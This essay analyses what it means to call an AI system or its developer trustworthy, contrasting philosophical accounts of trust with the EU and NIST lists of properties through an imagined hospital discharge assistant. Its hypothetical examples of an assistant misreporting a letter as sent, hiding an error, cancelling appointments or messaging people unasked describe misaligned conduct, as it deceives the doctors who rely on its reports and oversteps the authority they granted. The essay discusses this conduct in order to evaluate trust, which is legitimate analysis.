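# What "trustworthy" means for AI systems and their developers

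## The question and the distinctions it needs

A person or thing is trustworthy if it would do what others trusted it to do, whether or not anyone trusts it. People now apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to the companies that build them, and they mean several different things by it. Some are asking about a system's reasoning, others about how it handles secrets or what it might do unasked. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others. Philosophers, management scholars and computer scientists have each developed some of the terms for distinguishing these questions.

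Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant built on a language model, a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. When a patient is ready to go home, the assistant reads their record and drafts the discharge letter, which sets out the diagnosis, the treatment on the ward and the medicines to continue. It can also send messages to the family doctor, the pharmacy and the patient. A software company developed the model and runs it on its own servers. Before the hospital starts using the assistant, its managers ask whether they can trust it.

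A doctor who asks this may want to know if she can follow how the assistant got from the record to the letter. If the draft halves the dose of a blood thinner, for example, she may ask whether the assistant picked up poor kidney function in Tuesday's blood test or copied an old prescription. Her concern is *interpretability*, the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. A patient is more likely to care about *privacy*, which means keeping information to the uses and recipients that suit the setting in which someone gave it. A psychiatric admission from ten years ago may belong in the record but not in a letter to a physiotherapist. The head of IT might worry that the assistant will message a patient's employer, cancel an appointment without being asked, or report sending a letter that it never sent. These are examples of *misbehaviour*, which is conduct by a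 system that breaks its instructions, exceeds its authority, deceives or causes harm, as distinct from an honest error. Covering up a misread scan would be misbehaviour, even if the misreading itself was an honest error.

The managers can ask the same questions about the company. They can ask whether it explains how it trained the model, warns the hospital before changing it, keeps copies of the records that pass through its servers, and will stay within what it agreed to do. A model could draft flawless letters even if the company behind it sells the logs, and a scrupulous company can release a model that goes wrong in ways nobody there foresaw. The question "Can we trust it?" leaves unclear whether the managers mean the model or the company.

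### Trusting someone to do something

A claim about trust is much less vague once it specifies who trusts whom to do what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* separates two-place trust ("A trusts B") from three-place trust ("A trusts B to do X"), a distinction it traces to the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh in 1960. You might trust your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. A is the trustor, B is the trustee, and X is the target of trust. A full description of X includes what the trustee is to do, for whom, under which conditions, and with what tolerance for failure. In the hospital, the ward doctor might trust the assistant to carry the current medication list into the letter without omissions, for adult patients with complete records. She might accept one slip in a thousand letters, provided she sees every draft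 before it goes out.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research on attitudes to AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) likewise propose replacing "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but people trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI (which produces text or images) and more than AI for managing staff. The hospital's assistant is both healthcare AI and generative AI, so the managers could not tell what their own patients think of it even from these narrower categories.

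Most philosophers treat the three-place form as basic and derive "A trusts B" from it, but a minority disagrees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind, and Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love. Hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as a three-place relation. These are decent arguments about where trust starts in human life, but they don't help the hospital much, because it can only test the assistant on something the assistant does. If the doctors say only "we trust it", they can easily extend their trust from drafting, where they have months of experience with the assistant, to sending messages, where they have none.

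### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, and either can exist without the other. Everett and colleagues distinguish both from trusting *behaviour*. They cite a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. So if the hospital finds that its doctors sign nine in ten drafts unchanged, it has learned how the doctors behave. They may be confident in the assistant or just at the end of a twelve-hour shift, and neither would show that the drafts are right.

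To trust someone or something is to accept being vulnerable to it in the belief that it will do what you trust it to do. There are marginal exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car half expecting trouble, but hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Hospitals presumably do not hand over patient records for that reason.

Relying on something is easier than trusting it. You rely on a chair to hold you, but if it breaks you have no one to resent. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the source of much of the later discussion, distinguishes the two by what happens on failure. People who trust can feel betrayed, while those who merely rely can only be disappointed. In one of Baier's examples, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, he would have upset their timekeeping but would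 not have let them down. Her other example is a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, and in that sense they still rely after they have stopped trusting.

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill: you count on them to care about you, or at least not to wish you harm. Later philosophers have objected that trust doesn't require this, since we seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us. They have also objected that relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment in her account, and some philosophers deny that a machine can be trusted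 rather than merely relied on. Despite these disputes, the distinction between betrayal and disappointment still holds, and it fits the hospital's cases fairly well. The patients have a grievance against the company if it promised to delete their records and kept them, but an overheating server is only an inconvenience.

Baier's second idea may be more useful here than the one about goodwill. She models trusting on *entrusting*, with the three-place form "A trusts B with valued thing C". We entrust things to others because we cannot look after everything we care about ourselves, but anyone well placed to look after a thing is also well placed to damage it. Identifying C shows what the trustor stands to lose. Baier admits that some cases are hard to fit to this form (it is hard to say exactly what you entrust to the strangers you pass in a dark street), but the hospital's case fits easily,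 since patients entrust it with their health and the information it holds about them.

A trustee's authority also has limits, and a trustee with good intentions can still overstep them. Baier's babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. As a babysitter, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, "however great his good will". A friend who hears your troubles in confidence is trusted only with knowing about them, so she may not try to fix them without asking. An assistant that finds a note about a patient's debts and writes to a charity on the patient's behalf would be making the babysitter's mistake. Some of the misbehaviour people fear is help of this sort, which even a well-meaning assistant could give.

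Yet the trustee nearly always needs some room for judgement. A reader of Baier's paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has none. Baier answered that the authorities in Washington had sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A child who finds one sealed has to decide whether to walk on to another or bring the letter home. The assistant will also meet unexpected obstacles, such as a family doctor who has retired or a pharmacy whose address no longer works, and no target of trust written in advance will cover them all. An assistant allowed no discretion will stop at each one, and a hospital that allows some has to specify how much.

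### What trust is for

Trust has a point only where something can go wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes trust as an attempt to anticipate the impact of behaviour under risk, and makes risk a precondition. In its example, a loan officer uses an AI credit score, and the applicant may default if the score is wrong. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) argues that a person who recognises no risk is therefore in a state of confidence rather than trust. The idea comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who gave the example of leaving the house each morning without a weapon and without thinking about it. By this standard, a doctor who signs the drafts because it has never occurred to her that they could be wrong is confident in the assistant but does not yet trust it.

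According to *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of the field, a trustor using an AI model needs to anticipate whether the model is correct, more than how it will behave. That seems right for a credit score or a program that reads X-rays, which only give answers. It fits the hospital's assistant only while the assistant is drafting. Once the assistant can send messages, the trustor also needs to anticipate how it will behave.

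Predictability is not enough for trust, however. In the management paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict his reaction, so no one will risk telling him anything. Similarly, an AI assistant that copied every record to an advertiser at two each night would be predictable but not trustworthy.

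Trust also makes cooperation simpler, because the parties have less reason to check up on each other. Mayer and colleagues expected trust to matter more as firms moved to self-directed teams whose work no manager could watch directly. The hospital is in much the same position, since the assistant saves a doctor little more than some typing if she has to reread the whole record to verify each letter.

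But the more a trustor monitors and constrains the trustee, the less she trusts it, at least beyond some threshold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home from work but then tails the car, and so no longer trusts the driver. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car seems different, because the lender still leaves the driving to the teenager. Nobody has said precisely where the line falls. Spot-checking one letter in twenty seems like buying insurance, while rereading every record, as a doctor might, seems like tailing the driver.

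[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "Spot checks on one letter in twenty look like the insurance, and a doctor rereading every record looks like the car behind."]

The hospital should aim for trust that matches the trustee's trustworthiness for the task, not for as much trust as it can get. Baier warned that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust as much as justice and fellowship do. Everett and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted AI too much when making risky financial decisions and when distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians.

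### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposals about what makes a trustee worth trusting to three factors. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets the trustee have influence in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, aside from any profit in it. *Integrity* is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles she finds acceptable.

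The factors can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. An honest mentor may know too little about the firm to help. An honest and brilliant mentor may feel no attachment to the employee, and might use a confessed mistake however best served the company. A kind but clumsy mentor could wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong person about the mistake. Ability is also specific to a domain. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with a call to an important customer. The hospital's assistant could similarly be good at drafting but bad at judging who should receive what it writes.

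Two cautions apply when using the model for software instead of colleagues. Mayer and colleagues describe *perceived* trustworthiness, which a trustor can misjudge, and they wrote about trustees who act with volition. *Trust in AI* holds that honesty and benevolence matter less for AI systems because they lack intentions. Everett and colleagues reply, in effect, that people judge AI systems on moral grounds anyway, and that a system can be both highly capable and deceptive. The hospital can avoid some of these problems by asking about the assistant's conduct, specifically whether its reports match what it did and whether it keeps to its limits when a shortcut is available.

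The company is a more ordinary trustee. It may have the ability to secure its servers but no particular concern for the patients. Its integrity depends on its principles as well as its consistency, since a patient who rejected the principle of profit at all costs would not consider a firm to have integrity just because it followed that principle consistently.

### Trusted and trustworthy in computer security

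Security engineers use "trusted" in a sense that can mislead other people. They call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, which states what the system must protect, and trustworthy if it will not fail. An intelligence officer who sells cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. "Trusted" here describes the officer's position, not anyone's attitude toward the officer.

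Suppose the hospital's policy is that records go only to people involved in the patient's care. Once the assistant can read records and send messages, it is a trusted component, even if every doctor on the ward is suspicious of it. The company's servers are trusted components too, as are any of its employees who can read the logs. Calling the assistant "trusted" in this sense means only that it is one more place where the policy can fail.

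The hospital can reduce that exposure without making the assistant any more trustworthy. It could remove the assistant's ability to send messages, restrict messages to a fixed list of recipients, or hold each one until a doctor approves it. But approval protects the patient only if the doctor reads the message and checks the address, so she becomes a trusted component too. Approval also does nothing about the copy of the record already on the company's servers.

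## The view that trustworthiness is a list of properties

Most official documents on trustworthy AI list properties that a trustworthy system has, such as safety, privacy and fairness, without giving a theory of trust. The reader is left to check a given system against the list. If trustworthiness is nothing more than having the listed properties, the hospital's managers can check for each one without needing a theory of trust.

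### The case for lists

Lists are easy to audit because an auditor can decide what counts as passing each item and assign the check to someone who knows the subject. At the hospital, a data protection officer could check what the company's servers keep while a pharmacist compares a sample of drafts with the drug charts. Neither needs a view on goodwill or betrayal. If the assistant fails, the managers learn which item it failed on.

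A list can also catch harms that a single definition would miss. Suppose the assistant writes full letters for patients who speak English and less detailed ones for patients who needed an interpreter. The doctors may follow its reasoning, no private information leaks, and the assistant breaks no instruction. A hospital that checked only for interpretability, privacy and misbehaviour could easily approve the assistant, but including fairness on its list would give it a reason to compare the two groups of letters.

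People can agree on a list of properties while disagreeing about the reasons for it. One manager may value privacy because exposure is degrading, and another because leaks lead to fraud, but both will include it. There is some evidence that people do agree on what to list. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines and related research, the largest of which covered 200 documents. Privacy is among the main principles in eight of the reviews, and fairness or justice in nine. The agreement is probably a little weaker than it looks, because the reviews must share many of their documents, and one of the nine that list fairness or justice chose its four principles in advance.

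### The European and American lists

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from a group of experts that the Commission had convened. CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was a member, put their number at 52, from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and academia. They asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, which in brief are:

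- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions
- safety, along with technical robustness
- privacy, along with sound governance of data
- transparency
- fairness, which takes in diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

Some of these headings cover several requirements. Transparency includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and accountability includes both audits and redress for people a system harms.

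The guidelines are not binding. The Commission still publishes them, along with a checklist from July 2020 that developers and users of AI can fill in to assess themselves. The checklist came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so the experts had no assistant like the hospital's to consider.

The American list is also voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, set it out in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), after 18 months of work with what NIST counts as more than 240 organisations. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are:

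- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives the list some structure. It treats validity and reliability as the base, because no system can be trustworthy without them, and accountability and transparency as related to all the other characteristics.

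In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise this framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. As of August 2026, NIST was still working on the revision. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a companion document on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

Both lists include two of the hospital's three concerns, privacy and interpretability (or something close to it). Neither has a heading for the third, misbehaviour, but both include safety, which overlaps with misbehaviour when a system does harm.

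| Concern | European Commission | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Part of transparency: explanations should suit the person who receives them | Shares a heading with explainability |
| Privacy | Shares a heading with data governance, which covers the quality of data and access to it | Has its own heading, which covers anonymity, confidentiality and control |
| Safety | Shares a heading with technical robustness, and includes a fallback plan | Has its own heading: no danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
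| Misbehaviour | No heading; oversight comes closest | No heading; safety, security and accountability each cover part of it |

NIST uses "interpretability" narrowly, to mean why a system made a decision and what the output means to the user. It uses "explainability" to mean how the system made the decision. A doctor puzzled by a system's recommendation to halve a patient's dose of blood thinner would want both.

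The gap in the last row matters more. Suppose the assistant reports sending a letter that it never sent, and the patient is unharmed because the family doctor calls to ask. The assistant deceived its users without endangering anyone. An auditor could file this under reliability or accountability, and a colleague at another hospital might file it elsewhere or not at all. A list can cover a new concern by broadening an existing heading, but then the results of two audits may not be comparable.

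### Turning a list into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the results. To build one from a list of properties, researchers write tasks for each property, run every system on them, score each property, and combine the scores. A privacy test might plant a confidential note in a patient's record and count how often the system includes it in letters to people who shouldn't see it. A busy buyer can then rank systems by their total scores, which is much of the appeal.

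Papademas and colleagues propose a more elaborate way of scoring a system, based on the European checklist. They argue that the guidelines cover the whole subject without quantifying any of it, and that existing technical tools quantify only one aspect at a time. Their method uses two algorithms from web search. PageRank gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. TrustRank starts from pages that human reviewers have approved and passes trust from them along their links. They arrange the seven requirements, their aspects and the components of those aspects as points in a network, and use the algorithms to estimate how trust spreads through it.

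The aim is to make assessment less subjective than a form that developers fill in about themselves. An algorithm may well make it harder to influence the final score. But web pages already contain links, while privacy and transparency do not. Somebody has to decide what goes into the network and what connects to what, and much of the subjectivity may move into those decisions.

A simple average also has problems. In this invented example, three discharge assistants each take four tests of 100 cases, and the figures show how many cases each assistant passed.

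| | Accuracy | Explanation | Privacy | Staying within authority | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 96 | 90 | 58 | 96 | 85 | 58 |
| Assistant B | 96 | 90 | 96 | 58 | 85 | 58 |
| Assistant C | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

A and B have the same average but fail in opposite ways. A puts confidential details into letters where they don't belong, while B keeps such details private but sends messages and cancels appointments without asking. The hospital could prevent most of B's failures in an afternoon by removing its ability to send or cancel anything. This would do little for A, because the leak is in the draft itself and a tired doctor may sign it. B is clearly the better choice for drafting alone, which the averages don't show.

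NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests judging each system by its lowest mark instead of its average. This exposes the weakness in A and B but still doesn't distinguish between them. It also ranks C well ahead, although C gets 15 drafts in 100 wrong and a hospital that cares most about medication lists might reject it first.

Weighting the properties doesn't settle the matter either. If privacy counts double, A scores 79.6 and B scores 87.2. If staying within authority counts double, the two scores swap. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which assistant scores higher, and a buyer who sees only the total won't know which properties that person favored. Even the score for a single property leaves out how serious each failure was, since leaking a psychiatric admission counts the same as leaking a dental appointment.

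### What researchers have meant by the word

Lists of properties might be more convincing if researchers agreed on what belongs on them. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, studied how the word is used at AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics of AI. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained "trustworthiness", and screened all but six extended abstracts. Of these 235 papers, they kept only 43, each of which contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of an algorithmic system and treated it as a measure, a result or a main theme. They excluded literature reviews, as well as papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it.

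Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the ways in which these papers conceive trustworthiness into seven themes:

- transparency, including explanations and openness about uncertainty
- benchmarks, audits and compliance with rules
- people's tendency to see AI systems as human-like
- ethical considerations, such as fairness and respect for what the user intends
- wider effects on society, including regulation and accountability for harm
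- justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness
- ready-made models and definitions, such as the ability, benevolence and integrity of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, or the definitions of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)

These seven themes don't all answer the same question. Robustness is a property of a system, an audit is something people do to it, and seeming human depends largely on the user's perception. Sorting papers into such themes also takes judgement. When three of the researchers separately coded a quarter of the papers, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after rounds of discussion.

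The papers covered the hospital's three concerns very unequally. Of the dimensions in ISO's standard on trustworthiness, transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and explainability in 12, but safety in only three. Eight papers listed privacy among the values to promote. This may partly reflect the choice of conferences, since many people who work on safety or privacy publish elsewhere. Still, the researchers in these communities study trustworthy AI professionally, and in their papers they have mostly used "trustworthy" to mean "open to inspection".

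The papers offered more definitions of trustworthiness than evidence of it. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 34 of the 43 had no explicit method for verifying or validating that a system has the properties in question. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, which can show only how trustworthy a system seems.

The main complaint in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues is that researchers rarely ask who sets the criteria for trustworthiness or whose harms count, and that they neglect corporate governance, market incentives and inequalities of power. A company with a mediocre product, for instance, has little reason to tell customers to trust it less. The European checklist is open to this problem when a developer uses it to assess its own system. Adding "power" as an eighth requirement would not help much, because the complaint is about who writes the list and who assesses systems against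 it.

### Objections to lists

A list of properties doesn't explain why each one belongs on it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that this is a problem even for a list that picks out trustworthy systems perfectly, because we still wouldn't know why it included, say, explainability but not transparency. This matters in practice because people draw up lists with familiar systems in mind, and if they don't know why an item is there, they can't tell whether it applies to an unfamiliar system.

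Simion and Kelp argue that a credit-scoring system ought to be explainable, since people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their chances. They doubt that a diagnostic system must be explainable to patients, who might understand little of the explanation, though the doctor who acts on the diagnosis may need one. They try to explain this difference with their own account, on which a trustworthy AI system fulfils the obligations that come with its function.

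The US government has asked NIST to remove some topics from its framework, while the European list includes diversity and environmental well-being among its seven requirements. Anyone who thinks either side is wrong will have to argue from something other than the lists. If fairness is part of trustworthiness only because 240 organisations once agreed to include it, a later process can drop it just as legitimately.

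Lists also mix the things people want from a system with the evidence that they are getting them. Patients want accurate letters and confidentiality, and transparency is mostly how anyone finds out whether they have them. NIST comes close to this point when it notes that a transparent system may be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is any better. People may also want transparency for its own sake, since a borrower who is refused a loan is arguably owed an explanation. Detailed records of every leak would be very useful to the hospital, but only because they would show that it shouldn't use the assistant. Yet if the company published them, a score that adds the properties together would give the assistant marks for transparency, which could offset some of the marks it loses for privacy.

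When two properties on a list conflict, the list gives no rule for choosing between them. NIST acknowledges this, citing conflicts between interpretability and privacy and between predictive accuracy and interpretability. It adds that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects fairness. NIST says that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake and should be open and justifiable. This is sensible advice about how to argue over a trade-off, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy a hospital should give up for privacy.

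### The defenders' reply

Defenders of lists can answer that a standard needs criteria people can apply, and a theory of trust doesn't supply them. The hospital has to decide this year whether to use the assistant, so it can't wait for philosophers to settle a debate about goodwill that began in 1986. Lists also help get work done inside companies. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that calling trustworthiness a matter of compliance can secure a budget for it when money and attention are short. They worry that compliance also lets firms meet the letter of a rule without fixing the problem, but they still recommend compliance frameworks as a practical starting point.

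The list seems to work without a theory of each property, at least in ordinary cases. A hospital can insist on smoke alarms without a theory of safety, and on leaving irrelevant psychiatric history out of letters without a theory of privacy. An auditor could also avoid mixing ends and evidence by keeping them in separate columns and never adding the two together.

The reply is much weaker on conflicts. Workable criteria are meant to help people decide, and the managers most need that help when two items conflict. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, so the managers must still do the hardest part of the work themselves.

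The hospital could set a minimum score for each item on the list instead of using a total, so that a good explanation can't make up for a leaked diagnosis. But to set these minimums, the managers would have to decide what the assistant is for, whose information it handles, and whether it may send anything itself. They could also treat each item as a separate commitment by the company, which would at least tell them whom to contact when the assistant fails.

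## The view that only people and institutions can be trusted

If the hospital treats each item on its list as a commitment by the company, it is trusting the company. Some philosophers think this is the only kind of trust available, because people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a lift, but can trust only the people and institutions behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, even called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" (Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*). If Metzinger is right, the managers should ask only whether the company is trustworthy, not whether the assistant is.

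### The argument from motives and responsibility

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the most thorough case for this view. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups. On *rational* accounts, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that they will do what you need, whatever their motives. On *affective* accounts, such as Baier's, you count on their goodwill and expect them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. On *normative* accounts, you expect them to do what they ought to do and hold them responsible if they don't. He then breaks trust into five components and checks AI against each.

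| Component of trust | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trustor is confident that the trustee will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| The trustor believes the trustee is competent | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| The trustor is vulnerable to what the trustee does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Failure could be a betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
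| The trustee has the right motive | Not required | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Ryan grants the first three components. Anyone who gets into a self-driving car is vulnerable to it. He treats competence as mostly a matter of engineering and expects it to improve with time, as it did for chess programs.

He argues that AI fails the affective test because goodwill requires caring, and caring requires feeling. A system can respond suitably to someone's distress without the distress mattering to it. The hospital's assistant might draft a tactful letter to a dying patient, but on this view it would not care whether the letter comforted the patient.

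The normative test requires a trustee who understands what someone is asking, can refuse for a good moral reason, and can fairly be blamed. If a friend tells you in confidence that he has kidnapped a politician, you should tell the police, and you can answer for that decision even if he feels betrayed. Ryan thinks an AI system can't answer for its decisions in this way, so it fails the normative test too.

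AI satisfies the remaining account, the rational one, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust at all. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they could trust him. Ryan thinks this is plainly wrong, because they are only relying on him. He also cites Onora O'Neill's observation that people sometimes trust beyond the evidence, as when they make peace with someone who has broken their trust before. Competent people who see the same record can disagree about whether to trust someone, even though they should agree about how reliable that person is.

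AI therefore fails two of the tests, and passing the third only justifies calling it "reliable". Ryan recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or dropping the phrase altogether.

The employer example may not show that trust requires more than prediction. Someone predicting the employer's behaviour carefully would notice that it depends on the sanctions and might well change if the law did. That prediction already gives the women a reason to be wary of him, without any claim about goodwill. Ryan could reply that they would still lack trust even if the law were certain never to change. That seems right about an employer, who could have respected them and doesn't, but it is less clear what follows for a system that has no motives.

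Ryan says that eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but can trust the company, or the people who work there. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can itself be trusted or whether talk of trusting it is shorthand for trusting its members. But a company has no feelings of its own either, so if feelings were essential, the hospital could trust only the company's employees. The company itself seems to qualify because it can make commitments and be held to them. The normative account therefore gives a better reason than the affective one for treating the company differently from the assistant.

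### The charge that the word shifts blame

Ryan also objects on practical grounds that calling an AI system trustworthy suggests it can bear responsibility, which may let the people who developed it, or chose to use it, avoid theirs. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines leave a gap in responsibility, because nobody controls them well enough to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Ryan answers that a company already has a duty to make sure its products don't harm people, and that making a product more autonomous doesn't remove that duty. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to say that the car made its own decision.

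Freiman reviews several versions of this charge. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet we hold them to account, partly because they keep records of who did what and why. She sees no reason why software companies should be different. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong accept talk of trust in AI if "AI" includes the people around the system, but think trust should ultimately go to the democratic and political culture in which it operates. Freiman himself warns that when people place their trust in a machine, those who design, audit and maintain it may escape moral and legal scrutiny.

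This is plausible, but neither Ryan nor Freiman gives an example of a company that escaped blame because someone had called its system trustworthy. The European guidelines use the word throughout and still make accountability one of their seven requirements. A hospital that wanted to avoid blame could tell a patient that "the AI made a mistake" just as easily if everyone called the system reliable instead of trustworthy.

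Freiman doubts that people will adopt the proposed vocabulary. Governments, engineers and investors already use the term "trustworthy AI", and he thinks that correcting them would waste the limited resources of people who work on AI ethics. He would rather those people examined who holds power over these systems and why some communities distrust them.

### Obligations without motives

Simion and Kelp object both to lists and to theories that require motives. They argue that even if we learned for certain that self-driving cars have no will, we would still think that some of them were trustworthy and others weren't. They therefore define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its function.

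An artefact can get its function in two ways. Its *design function* comes from its designer's intentions, so a knife is for cutting because its maker meant it to cut. Its *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Knives still exist partly because earlier knives cut things and people benefited. Hearts have etiological functions too, though nobody designed them. A function sets a standard for working properly, and an AI system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to meet that standard. How strong the disposition must be to count as trustworthy, and for which tasks, depends on context. A ward doctor thinking of drafting and the head of IT thinking of messages could therefore disagree about whether the assistant is "trustworthy" without contradicting each other.

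This account has to deal with systems that work exactly as their designers intended but should work differently. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting system designed in a way that leaves it unable to recognise ordinary tumours. It fulfils its design function, but people keep making cancer-detecting systems because they find tumours, which makes finding tumours their etiological function. That function takes priority when the two conflict, so the system is untrustworthy.

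The same reasoning covers some systems with a bad purpose. If the company had secretly designed the discharge assistant to recommend a sponsor's drug when a cheaper one would work, each biased letter would fulfil the assistant's design function. But if hospitals keep using discharge assistants because the letters are accurate, the biased letters breach the standard that takes priority.

Simion and Kelp's account works less well when a whole type of system exists for a bad purpose. Some programs write fraudulent emails to steal people's bank passwords, and thieves keep making them because they work. On this account, a program that steals passwords efficiently fulfills its obligations and is therefore trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could accept this, since a burglar can have a trustworthy lookout. But then a trustworthy system may be dangerous to everyone except its owner, which is not what most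 people want the word to mean.

The account also depends on how we classify a system. If the biased assistant counts as a marketing tool, and marketing tools survive because they sell things, then its job is to recommend the sponsor's drug. New types of AI system also appear often, and the first system of a type has no history of success that could override what its designer wanted.

Ryan could also object that these are obligations in name only, since a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning but nobody blames it. Simion and Kelp can agree that machines are not blameworthy, because their account shows only that a system can fall short of a standard without having motives. It leaves open who is responsible when that happens.

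### A separate notion of trust for AI

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, accept that current AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations. They think the word "trustworthy" is meant to cover what performance leaves out, because accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one of the seven requirements in the European guidelines. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems have matched or beaten human doctors in tests, but some do much worse on dark skin. It is also practically impossible to reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong one.

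Zanotti and colleagues propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require that the trustee is reliable, that there is some ethical assurance beyond reliability, and that the trustor is vulnerable in a risky situation. If a colleague called Jessie holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, the ethical assurance is her moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose. With an AI system, it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues don't extend this notion of trust to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act more independently, are harder to understand, and increasingly make decisions that greatly affect people's lives.

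Their proposal avoids the charge of conceptual nonsense because it doesn't attribute human qualities to machines. They reject the alternative of widening "reliable" to include ethics and keeping "trust" for people, because they think it would encourage people to treat ethics as something engineers can settle at the design stage, which would itself take responsibility away from humans. They add that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability.

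Neither reply succeeds as it stands. Engineers could treat fairness as a technical problem under the heading "trustworthy" just as easily. One of Zanotti and colleagues' examples of reliance is a seat belt, which people rely on when they are very vulnerable. Their skin cancer example is also partly about reliability, because a hospital that specified "for patients of every skin colour" would find the fault by measuring accuracy. Their better argument is that a broader word is useful, because people who ask only whether a system is reliable often look at its average score, and a broader word might remind them to look further.

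### Trust as not checking

Objects can also be trusted if trust is defined by the trustor's state of mind instead of the trustee's. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as relying on something while no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope in this sense if she climbs without thinking about whether it will hold, even though the rope has no goodwill toward her. Nguyen thinks objects can even betray us, as our own memories can, because we have made them part of how we think and act.

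A doctor who no longer questions the assistant's medication lists trusts it in this sense. Nguyen explains why this trust is useful, since the doctor has many other things to think about, and why it is dangerous, but says much less about whether the assistant deserves it.

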